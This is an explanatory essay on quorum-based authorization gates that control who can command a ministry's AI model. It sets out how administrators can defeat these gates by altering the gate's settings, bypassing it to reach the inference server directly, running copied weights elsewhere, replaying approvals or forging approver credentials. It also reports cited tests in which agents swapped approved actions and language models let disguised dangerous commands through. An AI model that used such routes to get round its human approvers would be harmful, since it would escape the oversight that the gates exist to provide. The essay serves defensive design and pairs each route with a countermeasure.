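# Root-privileged administrators and software authorization gates around AI models

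## What an authorization gate is and who administers it

An authorization gate is software that passes a command to an AI model only if the required approvals are present and valid, much as a large cheque may require a second signature. The usual rule is a quorum, meaning that at least k of n named approvers must consent. This keeps one person from misusing the model through the official channel. The gate's administrators are the people who set up and maintain the machines and accounts it depends on, whatever their job titles. Many of them can change the gate or bypass it. Whether software can constrain its own administrators is an old question in computer security. It matters more when the software controls how a few officials can use an AI system able to do the work of many subordinates.

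### One command, from request to model

Suppose a ministry runs an AI model that can use the ministry's other systems to release funds, suspend accounts and send orders to field offices. Every request goes through a gate. The gate passes routine requests at once, but the ministry requires three of five named approvers to consent to any command on a short list.

The model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored on disk as large files. To run the model, a program called an inference server loads the weights into memory, accepts requests and computes responses. Anyone who can read the files can load them into an inference server elsewhere that has no gate.

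The ministry runs the gate and the inference server in containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, which the host machine's operating system isolates from other programs on that machine. The ministry rents the machines from a commercial cloud provider, and engineers manage them as a single group, called a cluster. They use Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns containers to machines, restarts containers that fail, and keeps a central description of everything that should be running. Engineers change the cluster by editing that description through Kubernetes' programming interface.

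Suppose an official wants the model to suspend all payments to one regional government. She signs in through the ministry's identity system, which checks passwords and devices and tells other programs who has signed in. The gate finds the command on its list, holds it, and notifies the five approvers. Each signs in, reads the command, and approves or declines it. An approval is a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The gate checks each signature against its table of five public keys, discards duplicates, and counts the rest. Once it has three valid signatures, it forwards the command over the cluster's internal network to the inference server. The model then works out the steps and sends instructions to the payment system, and the gate logs the request, the approvals and the outcome.

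The requirement for three signatures is only a setting in the gate. The model does not enforce it, and the inference server answers any well-formed request that reaches it by a permitted route.

### Who can change the path

Root is the account with full rights over one machine's operating system. On the machine that runs the gate, a person with root can replace the program, edit the table of public keys, or change the count in memory while the program runs. On a machine that runs the inference server, they can copy the weights or send the server a command locally, bypassing the gate. Container isolation doesn't prevent this on ordinary hardware, because the host's operating system enforces the isolation and root controls that operating system.

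The cluster-admin role gives its holder full rights over a Kubernetes cluster through its API, without a login on any particular machine. The holder can replace the gate with a different version, set the quorum to one, read credentials stored in the cluster, or open a network route to the inference server that bypasses the gate. The holder can also start a second inference server with the same weights and no gate. Kubernetes carries out these changes as it would any other.

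The owner of the cloud account controls the infrastructure on which both the machines and the cluster run. They can copy any machine's disks, rewrite the network rules, and grant anyone administrator rights over the machines or the cluster. A ministry that bought its own hardware would have no such account, but someone would still hold similar powers over the server room.

An identity administrator resets passwords, registers new phones and security keys, and maintains the group of approvers, but may never work on the gate itself. If the gate relies on the identity system for any of this, a false approver can produce approvals that look entirely correct.

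A developer who can deploy the gate's code can change the counting rule in the next release. The people who run the build system, which turns source code into the container that runs, can also change the rule without altering the code that reviewers read.

An administrator who keeps the logs can alter or delete evidence, although doing so does not send a command to the model. An administrator who expects to leave no trace has less reason to refrain from misuse.

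An organisation chart might divide these roles among six people in four departments, but in a small team two or three engineers may well hold them all. Someone with one role can often obtain another. The cloud account's owner can usually obtain cluster-admin, and a cluster-admin can usually obtain root on the underlying machines. The effective threshold, meaning the smallest number of people who can get a command to the model by any route, may therefore be one even when the gate is set to require three.

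### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The standard for judging a mechanism like this comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances might safely share one computer. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. Any implementation had to meet three conditions. It must always be invoked, so that no access escapes the check; it must be tamper-proof; and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) restates these conditions almost unchanged for AI systems that handle money.

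The ministry's gate does badly against these criteria. The check is not always invoked, because a second inference server has no gate in front of it. Anyone with root or the right to deploy code can tamper with the gate, and Anderson ruled out any guarantee for a mechanism that someone could alter "either programatically or manually". The gate may be a small program, but it works only if the operating system, Kubernetes and the identity system work too. The 1972 study already described validating an operating system of 100,000 instructions as practically impossible, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines.

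The study's "malicious user" has ordinary access to the computer and looks for a flaw that will give them supervisory control, whereas the ministry's administrators have that control as part of their job. An appendix by Clark Weissman comes closer to the administrators' case. It ranks eight levels of control over a machine, from watching a display to rewiring the hardware. At the seventh level, a person's code runs with the same privileges as the software that supervises the machine, and Weissman called the supervising software "entirely defenseless" against such code. Root on a modern server is usually close to that seventh level.

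The Air Force already relied on vetting to guard against insiders. If everyone on the system holds the highest clearance, the internal threat is, as Anderson put it, "eliminated by definition". The study nevertheless cited Martin and Mitchell, two cryptologists at the US National Security Agency who defected to the Soviet Union in 1960, as a reason to worry at least as much about cleared people who later become disloyal.

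The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security rule to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the rule fails if the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason for confidence in it. For the 3-of-5 rule, the trusted computing base includes the gate and its settings, the table of public keys, the identity system, the build system, the network rules, Kubernetes, the host operating systems, the cloud provider's controls, the inference server, and the storage that holds the weights.

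Anyone who can change a component at will controls how it behaves, so the gate's rule holds only while that person leaves the component alone. By this test, root, cluster-admin, the cloud account owner, the identity administrator and the deployer all belong to the trusted computing base, although people are not strictly components. The log keeper belongs to the trusted computing base of a related rule, that every command leaves an accurate record.

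Recent designs for authorization gates around AI agents (models that act through software tools) mostly trust the gates' administrators. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a prototype that assumes a trusted host under the maintainers' control and keeps its record of current permissions in SQLite, a database that is normally stored in an ordinary file. The paper states that compromise of the gateway or of that record defeats the corresponding guarantee. *Faramesh* (2026) places "privileged human operators" outside its trusted computing base (the parts of a system that its security depends on), but also lists misuse of privilege among the problems it does not try to solve. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if an operator can rewrite the component that decides which actions go ahead, the guarantee depends on that operator.

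Much of this work treats the AI agent as the adversary. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires a monitor that the agent it controls cannot modify. The ministry's gate could meet that requirement even if every engineer on the platform team were free to rewrite it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, sets a stronger condition, that the monitor and the path by which it sends out actions must be protected from modification. This is the right condition, but *Agenra* only assumes it, so somebody else has to ensure that it holds.

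*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) holds that an attacker must compromise at least k distinct signatories to capture a k-of-n quorum system. It supports this with seven scenarios of 1,000 events each, including too few signatures, an invalid signature, and one person's key presented twice. The verifier rejected every event whose signatures fell short of the threshold. But all seven scenarios leave the verifier intact and vary only the signatures and the threshold. For the ministry, such results are good evidence that a gate would stop an outsider, or two dishonest approvers acting together. They are little evidence that it would stop a person with root on the gate's machine, who doesn't need anyone's key. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states that getting its own approval rules right does not establish that an implementation has the properties of a reference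 monitor.

### Why this matters for seizures of power

In most organisations, an administrator who can bypass an approval rule creates a risk of fraud or accident. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect worse where the AI is powerful enough. Even dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace those people could remove that check, particularly if the systems are loyal to a single leader. Other dangers described in the report are AI systems with secret loyalties and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. According to the report, the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

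One of its proposals amounts to a quorum. Orders to military AI systems should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. An appendix suggests that larger changes of strategic objective could require more people. A 3-of-5 gate is an obvious way to build this, and it would give five people some of the power that whole armies and civil services used to have to refuse orders.

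An authorization gate is a weaker check if an administrator can bypass it. Heads of state and chief executives seldom have root access themselves, but they can appoint, promote and dismiss the people who do, or those people's managers. If a gate requires three approvers and a leader cannot persuade them, one compliant engineer with root access may be enough to get around it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes "instructions inserted by insiders" among the ways to take over an AI-controlled military, and the culprits it considers include people already in political power. Vetting offers little protection against such people because they are at the top of the system that does it.

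Forethought says information security measures must withstand "even the most senior insiders". For models without guardrails, meaning versions that do not refuse harmful requests, it suggests either allowing access only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or requiring permission from several people. To prevent anyone from planting a secret loyalty, it recommends separation of duties, so that different teams control different stages of development. It also recommends having more than one person review all development code and strictly controlling access to the weights. Finally, it proposes taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, storing copies in several safe places, and checking regularly that the fingerprint still matches.

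These measures only partly address the ministry's problem. Code review constrains the deployer, though according to the report two people could conspire to write and approve the same bad change. Checking a model's fingerprint reveals altered weights, but not an unapproved command that an administrator sends to the unaltered model. The detailed advice is for AI developers. For governments, the report has one line in a summary table, which recommends strong information security in government and military systems. A ministry that followed the report would have a quorum, but the report does not settle who should run the machines the quorum depends on, even though it lists heads of state among the likely culprits.

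Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that each one makes seizing power harder and that many people would try only if they had an easy opportunity. By that reasoning, even a gate that one administrator can defeat has some value, because the leader must still ask the administrator, who can refuse or report the request. The gate's value depends a good deal on whether the leader can replace an administrator who refuses.

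## What a signature check proves and what it assumes

Digital signatures are the strongest part of the ministry's gate. Root access to the gate's machine does not help anyone forge one, because the approvers keep their private keys on other devices. But the gate also relies on software, settings and network rules, which administrators can change to get an unapproved command to the model.

### The check, step by step

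Before anyone approves the order to suspend all payments to one regional government, the gate fixes the exact text that the approvers will sign. It writes the command in a canonical form, which allows only one spelling of each command, down to the order of its fields and the format of its numbers. Otherwise two programs could write the same command differently and disagree about whether a signature matches it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports this problem in a Microsoft toolkit for AI agents, where three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a mismatch in a verifier written in another programming language. The fault blocks valid approvals but does not let invalid ones through.

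The gate then adds a one-time number, or nonce, and an expiry time. The nonce makes each request unique, even when the same command is sent again later. The gate passes the command, nonce and expiry time through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value called a digest. With a sound hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts that share a digest, so signing the digest amounts to signing the whole text.

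Each approver who consents signs the digest on their own phone or security key. The gate then counts the public keys in its table that have at least one valid signature, so an approver who signs three times still counts once.

Write c for the command, r for the nonce, t for the expiry time, S for the signatures received, pk₁ to pkₙ for the public keys, and U for the record of nonces already used. The digest is d = H(c, r, t), where H is the hash function. The gate accepts the command if and only if

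> |{ i : Verify(pkᵢ, d, s) = 1 for some s in S }| ≥ k, and now ≤ t, and r ∉ U.

The term in bars is the number of approvers who have validly signed, and the ministry requires at least three out of five. The other two conditions are that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used it before.

When the gate accepts a request, it adds r to U and forwards c. It must do both as a single step, or two copies of a request arriving together could both use the same approvals. It must also forward the same text that it hashed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an early version of a gate that checked only a description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file that was due to run. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Another early version allowed approvals to be reused and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts.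 Limiting each approval to one use raised this to 100%.

Verifying approvals takes little computing. Kodathala and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds to verify one approval on a laptop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, notes that the work of checking separate signatures grows with the number of approvers. A threshold signature, which combines the approvals into one, avoids that growth but needs a more complicated signing procedure. Either way, most of the delay probably comes from waiting for people to respond.

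### What unforgeable signatures guarantee

A signature scheme is unforgeable if an attacker without the private key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages they chose. So if an unaltered gate accepts a command, at least k of the private keys that match its table were used to sign that command, with that nonce and expiry. Signatures on an earlier order cannot be reused for a new one. Anyone who has the public keys can repeat the check later without trusting the gate.

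*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes a test with three rules, which required one signer, both of two signers, or two of three. Every improper action went through when the attacker controlled as many signers as the rule required, and none did otherwise.

A signature check proves which key signed a decision. Treating that as proof of who approved it assumes that the key still belongs to the right person, which depends on whoever issues the approvers' credentials. Trusting the decision also assumes that the approver is acting in good faith. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* acknowledges that a key's rightful holder can validly sign a malicious decision, although the holder cannot later deny having signed it.

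A signature check also assumes that the approver saw the command the device signed. Kodathala and colleagues examined this assumption with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security protocol has a stated property or finds an attack. They modelled a gateway that asks one user to approve an AI agent's actions by phone. Tamarin proved that an outside judge would accept an approval only if the user's device had signed exactly that action. To prove that the user had agreed to the action, they had to assume that users rely on the gateway's description of the action and ignore the agent's, that nobody else can register a user's first key, and that the web page shows the action the device is about to sign. Without the assumption about the page, Tamarin found an attack in which the page displays one action and has the device sign another. The user has no independent way to notice this, because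 the device does not display what it signs.

The same paper measures how much the displayed text can matter, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read a card the gateway generated from the actual command. In one case, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied it to another address. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused the card. No people took part, so the figures don't measure how often a ministry's approvers would notice an attack, but they show that even an attentive approver cannot object to something the page leaves out.

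An approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, had an AI coding agent run an approved command to record changes to some files. In 9 of 20 runs, a script already in the project added a file that the approver had not meant to include. Wang then tried a token that tied each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. It made almost no difference, because the command itself had not changed. The ministry has the same problem if its payment system keeps a list of which accounts belong to each region. An administrator who edits that list can make a properly approved command suspend payments to somebody else.

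### What the gate takes on trust

The approvers sign only the command, the nonce and the expiry time. Everything else in the acceptance rule comes from the machine that applies it.

Root can directly change three of these inputs: the gate's program, the table of public keys and the value of k. The formula describes only what the program should compute, and it gives the same result whether the five keys belong to five officials or one engineer holds them all.

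The gate also depends on its clock, since anyone who sets the clock back can revive an expired approval. Restoring an old copy of U, the record of used approvals, can also make a used approval work again. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks that run AI agents. In five of them, an approval that normally worked only once worked again after the testers restored an earlier saved state. Administrators routinely restore backups, so this could happen by accident. A short expiry limits the damage, because once an approval has expired, reusing it also requires setting the clock back.

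One assumption does not appear in the formula at all, namely that no other path reaches the model.

The approvers could sign k and the key table along with each command. An auditor who later read the signatures would then know which rule the approvers thought they were using. Signing these values would not stop an altered gate from forwarding the command, because the altered program could ignore them.

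### Altering the gate

An administrator can defeat the gate by altering its program or any input it trusts, by bypassing it, or by posing as an approver.

Some alterations are fairly easy to catch afterwards. If an administrator sets k to one, the gate will forward a command that has a single valid signature. The administrator can write a false log entry saying that three people approved, but cannot produce the two missing signatures. An outside body with its own copy of the public keys and the rule would find the shortfall if it learned of the command and asked for the signatures. This is an advantage over a plain "approved" entry in a database, which an administrator can easily forge. Kodathala and colleagues judged that none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider can verify in this way.

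Altering the page the approvers read is harder to catch. Three honest officials see an order to suspend one late payment, but their devices sign an order to suspend all late payments. The gate then counts three genuine signatures on the command it forwards, and the outside body's check succeeds too. The only evidence of the switch is the approvers' memory of what they saw, or a screenshot if somebody took one.

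A separate phone is not enough to prevent this. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, the gateway sends the phone the page it displays, so the gateway's administrator could change that page. It would be better for the approver's device to receive the command itself, build the display with software that the gate's administrators do not control, and compute the digest from the same text. The people who maintain the device's software would then be part of the trusted computing base.

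### Reaching the model without the gate

An administrator can bypass the gate without changing it by sending commands straight to the inference server or running the weights on another server. The gate's code still matches the approved version, its settings are correct, and its log contains nothing unusual because those commands never passed through it.

A model instructed to refuse commands that arrive without approvals may still allow them. Jing tested a simple version of this safeguard by instructing three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. GPT-6 Astra, the most permissive, let through all 59 of its disguised cases. An administrator who controls the inference server can also delete the instruction. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* likewise finds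 that a signer threshold limits who can construct a valid proof of approval but does not make a model obey.

A more promising remedy is for the systems that receive the model's instructions to require proof of approval. Kodathala and colleagues propose that the gateway issue a short-lived signed token for one exact action, which the receiving system checks and accepts only once. However, an administrator with root on the gateway could issue tokens too. The ministry's payment system could instead check the approvers' own signatures. A stolen copy of the model could then still write plans and analyse data, but the payment system would reject its instructions. This would work only if each signature covered the instruction that the payment system receives, and if different people administered the payment system and the gate.

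The table compares the main forms of alteration and circumvention. The traces it lists are useful only if the administrator cannot delete them.

| What the administrator does | Assumption that fails | Privilege needed | Trace left | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the gate's program | The gate runs the agreed code | Root on the gate's machine, cluster-admin, or the right to deploy code | A changed file or Kubernetes record; possibly nothing if root changes only the memory | Someone else keeps a fingerprint of the agreed program and compares it regularly |
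| Alters k or the key table | The settings match the agreed rule | Root, cluster-admin, or write access to the settings | A command without enough signatures from the real approvers | An outside body rechecks the signatures with its own copy of the rule |
| Sets the clock back or restores an old record of used approvals | The time and the record are current | Root, or the right to restore backups | The same nonce twice in a log kept elsewhere | Short expiry times and a second copy of the record |
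| Alters the page that approvers read | Approvers see what they sign | Root, cluster-admin, or the right to deploy code | Genuine signatures on a command that the approvers do not recognise | The approver's device builds the display from the text it signs |
| Sends a command directly to the inference server, or starts a second one | No other path reaches the model | Root on the inference machine, cluster-admin, or, for a direct route, control of the network rules | Nothing in the gate's log; perhaps a network or Kubernetes record; an instruction with no matching approval | Receiving systems check the approvers' signatures |
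| Copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | Only the ministry's servers can run the model | Read access to the storage, root on the inference machine, or ownership of the cloud account | A record of the copying, if the ministry logs it; nothing in its records of later use | Fewer people with read access, limits on outgoing traffic, and encryption of the weights |

### How recent designs treat the administrator

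In their threat model, Kodathala and colleagues explicitly assume that the gateway's host is sound, including its policy, credentials and stored records, and they leave out routes to the protected systems that bypass the gateway. These assumptions exclude both alteration and circumvention. Their proofs are good evidence that an AI agent cannot obtain or reuse an approval in the ways they modelled, but the proofs do not cover an administrator of the gateway.

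Jing's design sounds closer to what the ministry needs, because separation of duties is the traditional defence against a dishonest insider. It has four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate ties an approval to the exact bytes of the file that will run, and the executor recomputes the file's digest just before running it. Recomputing the digest raised the share of blocked attempts to change an action or misuse its approval from 61.3% to 90.3%.

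Jing tested eight versions of the system on a benchmark of 313 cases. With no controls, 98.3% of the disguised dangerous commands that could run succeeded. The full set of rules and approval checks cut this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox, through which the operating system restricts what the agent's programs can do, cut it to 7.7%. The controls also led the system to refuse 11.1% of harmless tasks. These figures count every request the gate referred to a person as if it had gone ahead, so they do not measure how well human approvers perform.

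The adversary in these tests is the AI agent, or someone who has taken control of it through its inputs. Jing assumes that this adversary cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the records. Digests of the gate and its policy, stored where the agent cannot write, make later changes detectable. But an administrator who could write to both places could replace a file and its digest together. Root also controls the operating system, which was the source of the last large improvement. Jing ran the four roles as separate programs on a single computer, so one person with full rights over it could have controlled them all.

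The gate's protection depends heavily on the agent's lack of access, as an accident during the tests showed. When Jing first ran the commands without the sandbox, two of them reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the change, and Jing restored the file. The results show that this kind of gate can stop most dangerous commands from an agent that cannot write to it, but not that it would resist a person who can.

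In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) put the check inside the model. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They added a private group of experts and trained only those. A trusted service supplies a yes-or-no value that determines whether a request may use the private group, and the text of the request cannot change that value. If the value is missing or malformed, the request gets only the original public experts.

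Across 64 adversarial scenarios, the system should have denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran on any of those occasions. Separate counters attached to the private experts matched the system's own logs. In a test of a more conventional method, an add-on set of weights with a software switch, parts of the add-on still ran 1,225 times while access was denied. For the ministry, a check inside the model would give some protection against circumvention, because a command sent straight to the inference server without the trusted value could not use the private experts.

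It would still reach the public experts, which might be able to suspend the payments. The private experts raised one model's score by 5 percentage points on one test and 21.3 on another, and made almost no difference on a third. Huang and Singh also assume that the adversary cannot modify the policy value, the weights, the inference program or the host, all of which an administrator may be able to change. They state that a compromised identity service or operating-system kernel can defeat the guarantee. They forced the private experts on during training, and anyone who controls the code could do the same afterwards. Their result of zero in 96 is therefore evidence about people who write requests to the model, and gives the ministry no evidence about the people who run its servers.

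If designers have mostly left out the administrator, a systematic search for threats should include them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) attempts such a search on systems in which people supervise an AI. Five of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their method, threat modelling, starts with a diagram of who sends what to whom and marks each privilege boundary, where one side has more rights than the other. They then look for six kinds of threat: false identity, tampering, unauthorised actions that leave no reliable record, disclosure of information, denial of service, and gaining extra privileges.

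The paper treats human oversight as a new target for attackers. Attackers may bribe or coerce the people who supervise the AI, and those people may then hide what they did if they can edit the logs. Attackers may also tamper with the supervisors' IT system. The paper recommends red teaming (hiring people to attack the system as a test), greater transparency about the system's components, encryption, intrusion detection and training.

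The diagram has places for users, the AI system, the supervisors, their IT system, an external advisory board and a "superior", such as the organisation's management. It has no separate place for the people who administer the machines. The diagram is meant to be extended with detail for real systems, so a ministry could add every administrator of the gate, the cluster and the identity system. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker poses as the clinic's IT support and emails a doctor to obtain the doctor's login. The clinic's real IT staff could probably reset that login without sending an email, which is why a ministry should add its administrators to the diagram.

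## Who can issue or replace an approver's credentials

IT staff who can reset an approver's login can often pose as that approver without altering or bypassing the gate. The gate then counts an approval as valid even though someone other than the named official gave it.

A credential is whatever a system accepts as evidence of a person's identity, such as a password, a phone or a private key. Somebody has to issue an approver's credential, replace it when the approver loses it, and cancel it when the approver leaves. Each of these tasks is an opportunity to put a false approver in place.

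### From enrolment to revocation

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues) contains the current rules on credentials from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for federal agencies. Binding, a central term in these rules, means recording that a particular password or device belongs to a particular account. The credential service provider keeps this record. In the ministry, that is the identity administrator's team.

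Enrolment begins when the ministry names a new approver. The identity administrator creates an account, checks the approver's identity, and binds their phone or security key to the account. A gate administrator then copies the device's public key into the gate's table. Either administrator could substitute their own key. NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, guidance for an earlier edition of the rules, advises providers to tie the identity check closely to the binding, so that the person who registers the device is the person they checked. This protects against impostors but not against dishonest administrators.

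NIST also requires providers to let people bind more than one device, so that a lost phone doesn't lock them out. If the ministry's gate allows this, it must treat several keys as belonging to one approver. An administrator could then add a spare key to an approver's entry and approve commands in that person's name while the approver's own phone kept working, and doing this for three approvers would make a quorum.

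Under the NIST rules, anyone who adds a device must first sign in to the account with a suitably strong method. The provider must then notify the account holder through a separate channel and support at least two notification addresses for each account. These rules protect well against an outsider with a stolen password, but less well against an identity administrator, who may be able to change the addresses or turn off the notices first.

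The approver holds the device in daily use but may not control everything on it. If the ministry issues the phones, a device administrator chooses and updates their software. The identity administrator decides how people sign in, including whether a password alone is enough.

When an approver loses a phone, the help desk or the identity administrator usually handles account recovery. NIST recognises four methods: a code the holder saved earlier, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted associate, and a repeat of the identity check. Providers may add others, such as a conversation with their staff, if they analyse the risk and document the method. For the most strictly checked accounts, the provider must compare the person's biometrics with a sample it took at their in-person enrolment.

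The provider operates all of these checks. It must hash saved codes so that staff cannot read them directly, but an administrator who can write to the record may be able to issue a new code. NIST's older guidance described account recovery as a common weak point.

Revoking a credential removes its binding to an account. The identity administrator normally does this when an approver leaves or reports a theft. If the gate keeps its own table of keys, a gate administrator must also delete the key there, or a dismissed approver can keep signing. NIST considers it usually worse to leave a compromised credential active than to revoke a good one by mistake. This mostly holds for the ministry too, because revoking a key cannot produce an approval. But an administrator who revokes three of the five keys can block every command on the list, and might then argue for using an emergency account that skips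 approval.

### Personal keys and login statements

The ministry's approvers sign each command with private keys that only they hold. Many organisations would find it easier to use the login service they already have. In that design, the gate sends the approver to the login service, she signs in and consents, and the service sends the gate a signed statement, called a token or an assertion, confirming that she has done so. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, covers this kind of arrangement in a companion volume on federation, where one system relies on another to identify users.

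Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) point out in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST report, that login statements let an organisation manage its access rules centrally and save staff from signing in again for every service. The ministry could also remove a departing approver in one place.

The cost appears when the gate counts approvals. With personal keys, it checks each approver's signature against that approver's own public key. With login statements, it checks every signature against the login service's public key, pk_L. Write d for the digest of the command, as before, and (i, d) for the statement "approver i consents to d". Leaving aside expiry and reuse, the gate accepts the command if and only if

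> |{ i : Verify(pk_L, (i, d), s) = 1 for some s in S }| ≥ k.

Under the login-statement design, the approver's number, i, is only part of the text that the login service signs. An attacker can therefore forge three approvals by using the service's private key three times, whereas the personal-key design would require three private keys, which three people keep on three devices. An administrator who can use the login service's key can forge a whole quorum for any value of k, so the effective threshold is one.

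Some gates would require only a token showing that the approver has signed in and a click on an "approve" button. Someone who can forge tokens could sign in as three officials and approve as each of them. An identity administrator without access to the signing key might do the same by resetting three officials' logins, although the officials would probably notice when their passwords stopped working.

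Personal keys don't help much if the gate automatically copies its key table from the identity system. The identity administrator can then replace three keys and again meet the threshold alone. An outside body with its own copy of the original keys could still detect the substitution. If approvals rely on login statements instead, the outside body has only the login service's public key, so a forged statement passes its check.

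### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds intrusion

In the intrusion discovered in December 2020, attackers reached thousands of organisations, including US federal agencies, through malicious code in a product from their supplier SolarWinds. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that the attackers then took over administrator accounts for Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets an organisation run its own login service, and obtained the signing certificates. They then made their own tokens, which let them read valuable email without passing multifactor authentication (a sign-in that requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone).

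*Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, describes the wider pattern. Some attackers stole a login service's keys and could then impersonate any user of that service. Others gained enough privileges to create their own keys, or even a fake login service. The agency did not regard these techniques as evidence of a design flaw in federation, because federation depends on trust in the components that check users and sign tokens. So there is no flaw for a software update to fix. The attackers needed the supplier's software and considerable skill to gain administrator rights over the login service, which the ministry's identity administrator may already have.

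### The stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest official account of the 2023 theft. The board brought together US officials and private experts to investigate serious cyber incidents. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

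The group had a single signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. But the company was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process led to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it work for businesses and governments too. This gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

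The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had built on a mailbox-access log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. Ten days after the State Department contacted it, the company realised that someone was making tokens outside its identity system, which showed no sign of a break-in.

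When the board reported, nobody had established how the group got the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created. It had publicly suggested that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that the key was "inadvertently exposed", but the board could not establish this.

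Both intrusions are strong evidence of what anyone who holds a signing key can do. The mail systems accepted the forged tokens because the signatures were valid, and one key was enough to impersonate hundreds of people, far more than the ministry's quorum of three. According to the official accounts, outside attackers carried out both intrusions, so the intrusions are not evidence that insiders often forge tokens.

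An insider might also be harder to catch. The State Department's alert picked up unusual access to mailboxes, but an administrator could work from the ministry's own network during office hours. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect. The best chance of discovery may be that an approver sees a decision recorded under her name and says she never made it.

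### Protecting the login service

After the 2023 theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers replace signing keys often and automatically. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest using a key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among several customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year if an organisation runs its own login service. Such limits would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. They offer little protection against an administrator who can use each new key. Keeping the key in dedicated hardware makes it harder to copy, but an administrator may still be able to use the hardware to sign.

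The board also recommended that providers record every token they issue and reject any token missing from the record. Google has rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible. This should stop a thief who has only the key, but an administrator who controls the login service could have it issue false tokens in the normal way, and they would appear in the record. The board adds that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login service, which would include the ministry's gate if the ministry rented its login service.

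The board also says providers should log all access to signing keys, keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires, and search them continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders and outsiders. Microsoft lacked the records to show when or how its key was stolen. Logging may deter an administrator, but a forged approval can take effect before anyone reads the log.

Two of the board's examples come closer to the personal-key design. Amazon's cloud service has customers sign each request so that the signature authorises only that action, and Oracle's requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair. The equivalent for a gate with named approvers is a separate signature from each approver on each command. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say their draft does not fully cover protections against threats such as insiders, so a ministry that followed all of it would still have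 to decide how far to trust its identity administrator.

### Keeping approvers' keys out of administrators' hands

The most useful protection is a private key that stays on a device the approver keeps. An administrator of the login service then cannot sign for the approver, even by forging login tokens. A separate security key is probably safer than a phone whose software the ministry manages. Some phones also copy keys to a cloud account, and anyone who can recover that account may be able to recover the keys.

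NIST notes that some devices can prove their make and capabilities during binding. The ministry could use this to reject keys that aren't held in approved hardware. An administrator could still buy an approved device and enrol it in an approver's name.

To prevent that, the ministry could require existing approvers to sign every change to the key table. Enrolling a new key should require at least as many approvers as authorizing a command. If commands required three approvers but enrolment required only two, two dishonest approvers could enrol a false key and use it to supply the third approval.

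A high enrolment threshold makes recovery harder. If three of five approvers must consent to a new key, the ministry can replace up to two lost keys, but if four must consent, it can replace only one. The ministry will want another way to restore the gate if too many keys are lost, and whoever controls that route has the power of a quorum. It is probably safest to make the route slow and public, for example by requiring all five officials to enrol again in person before witnesses.

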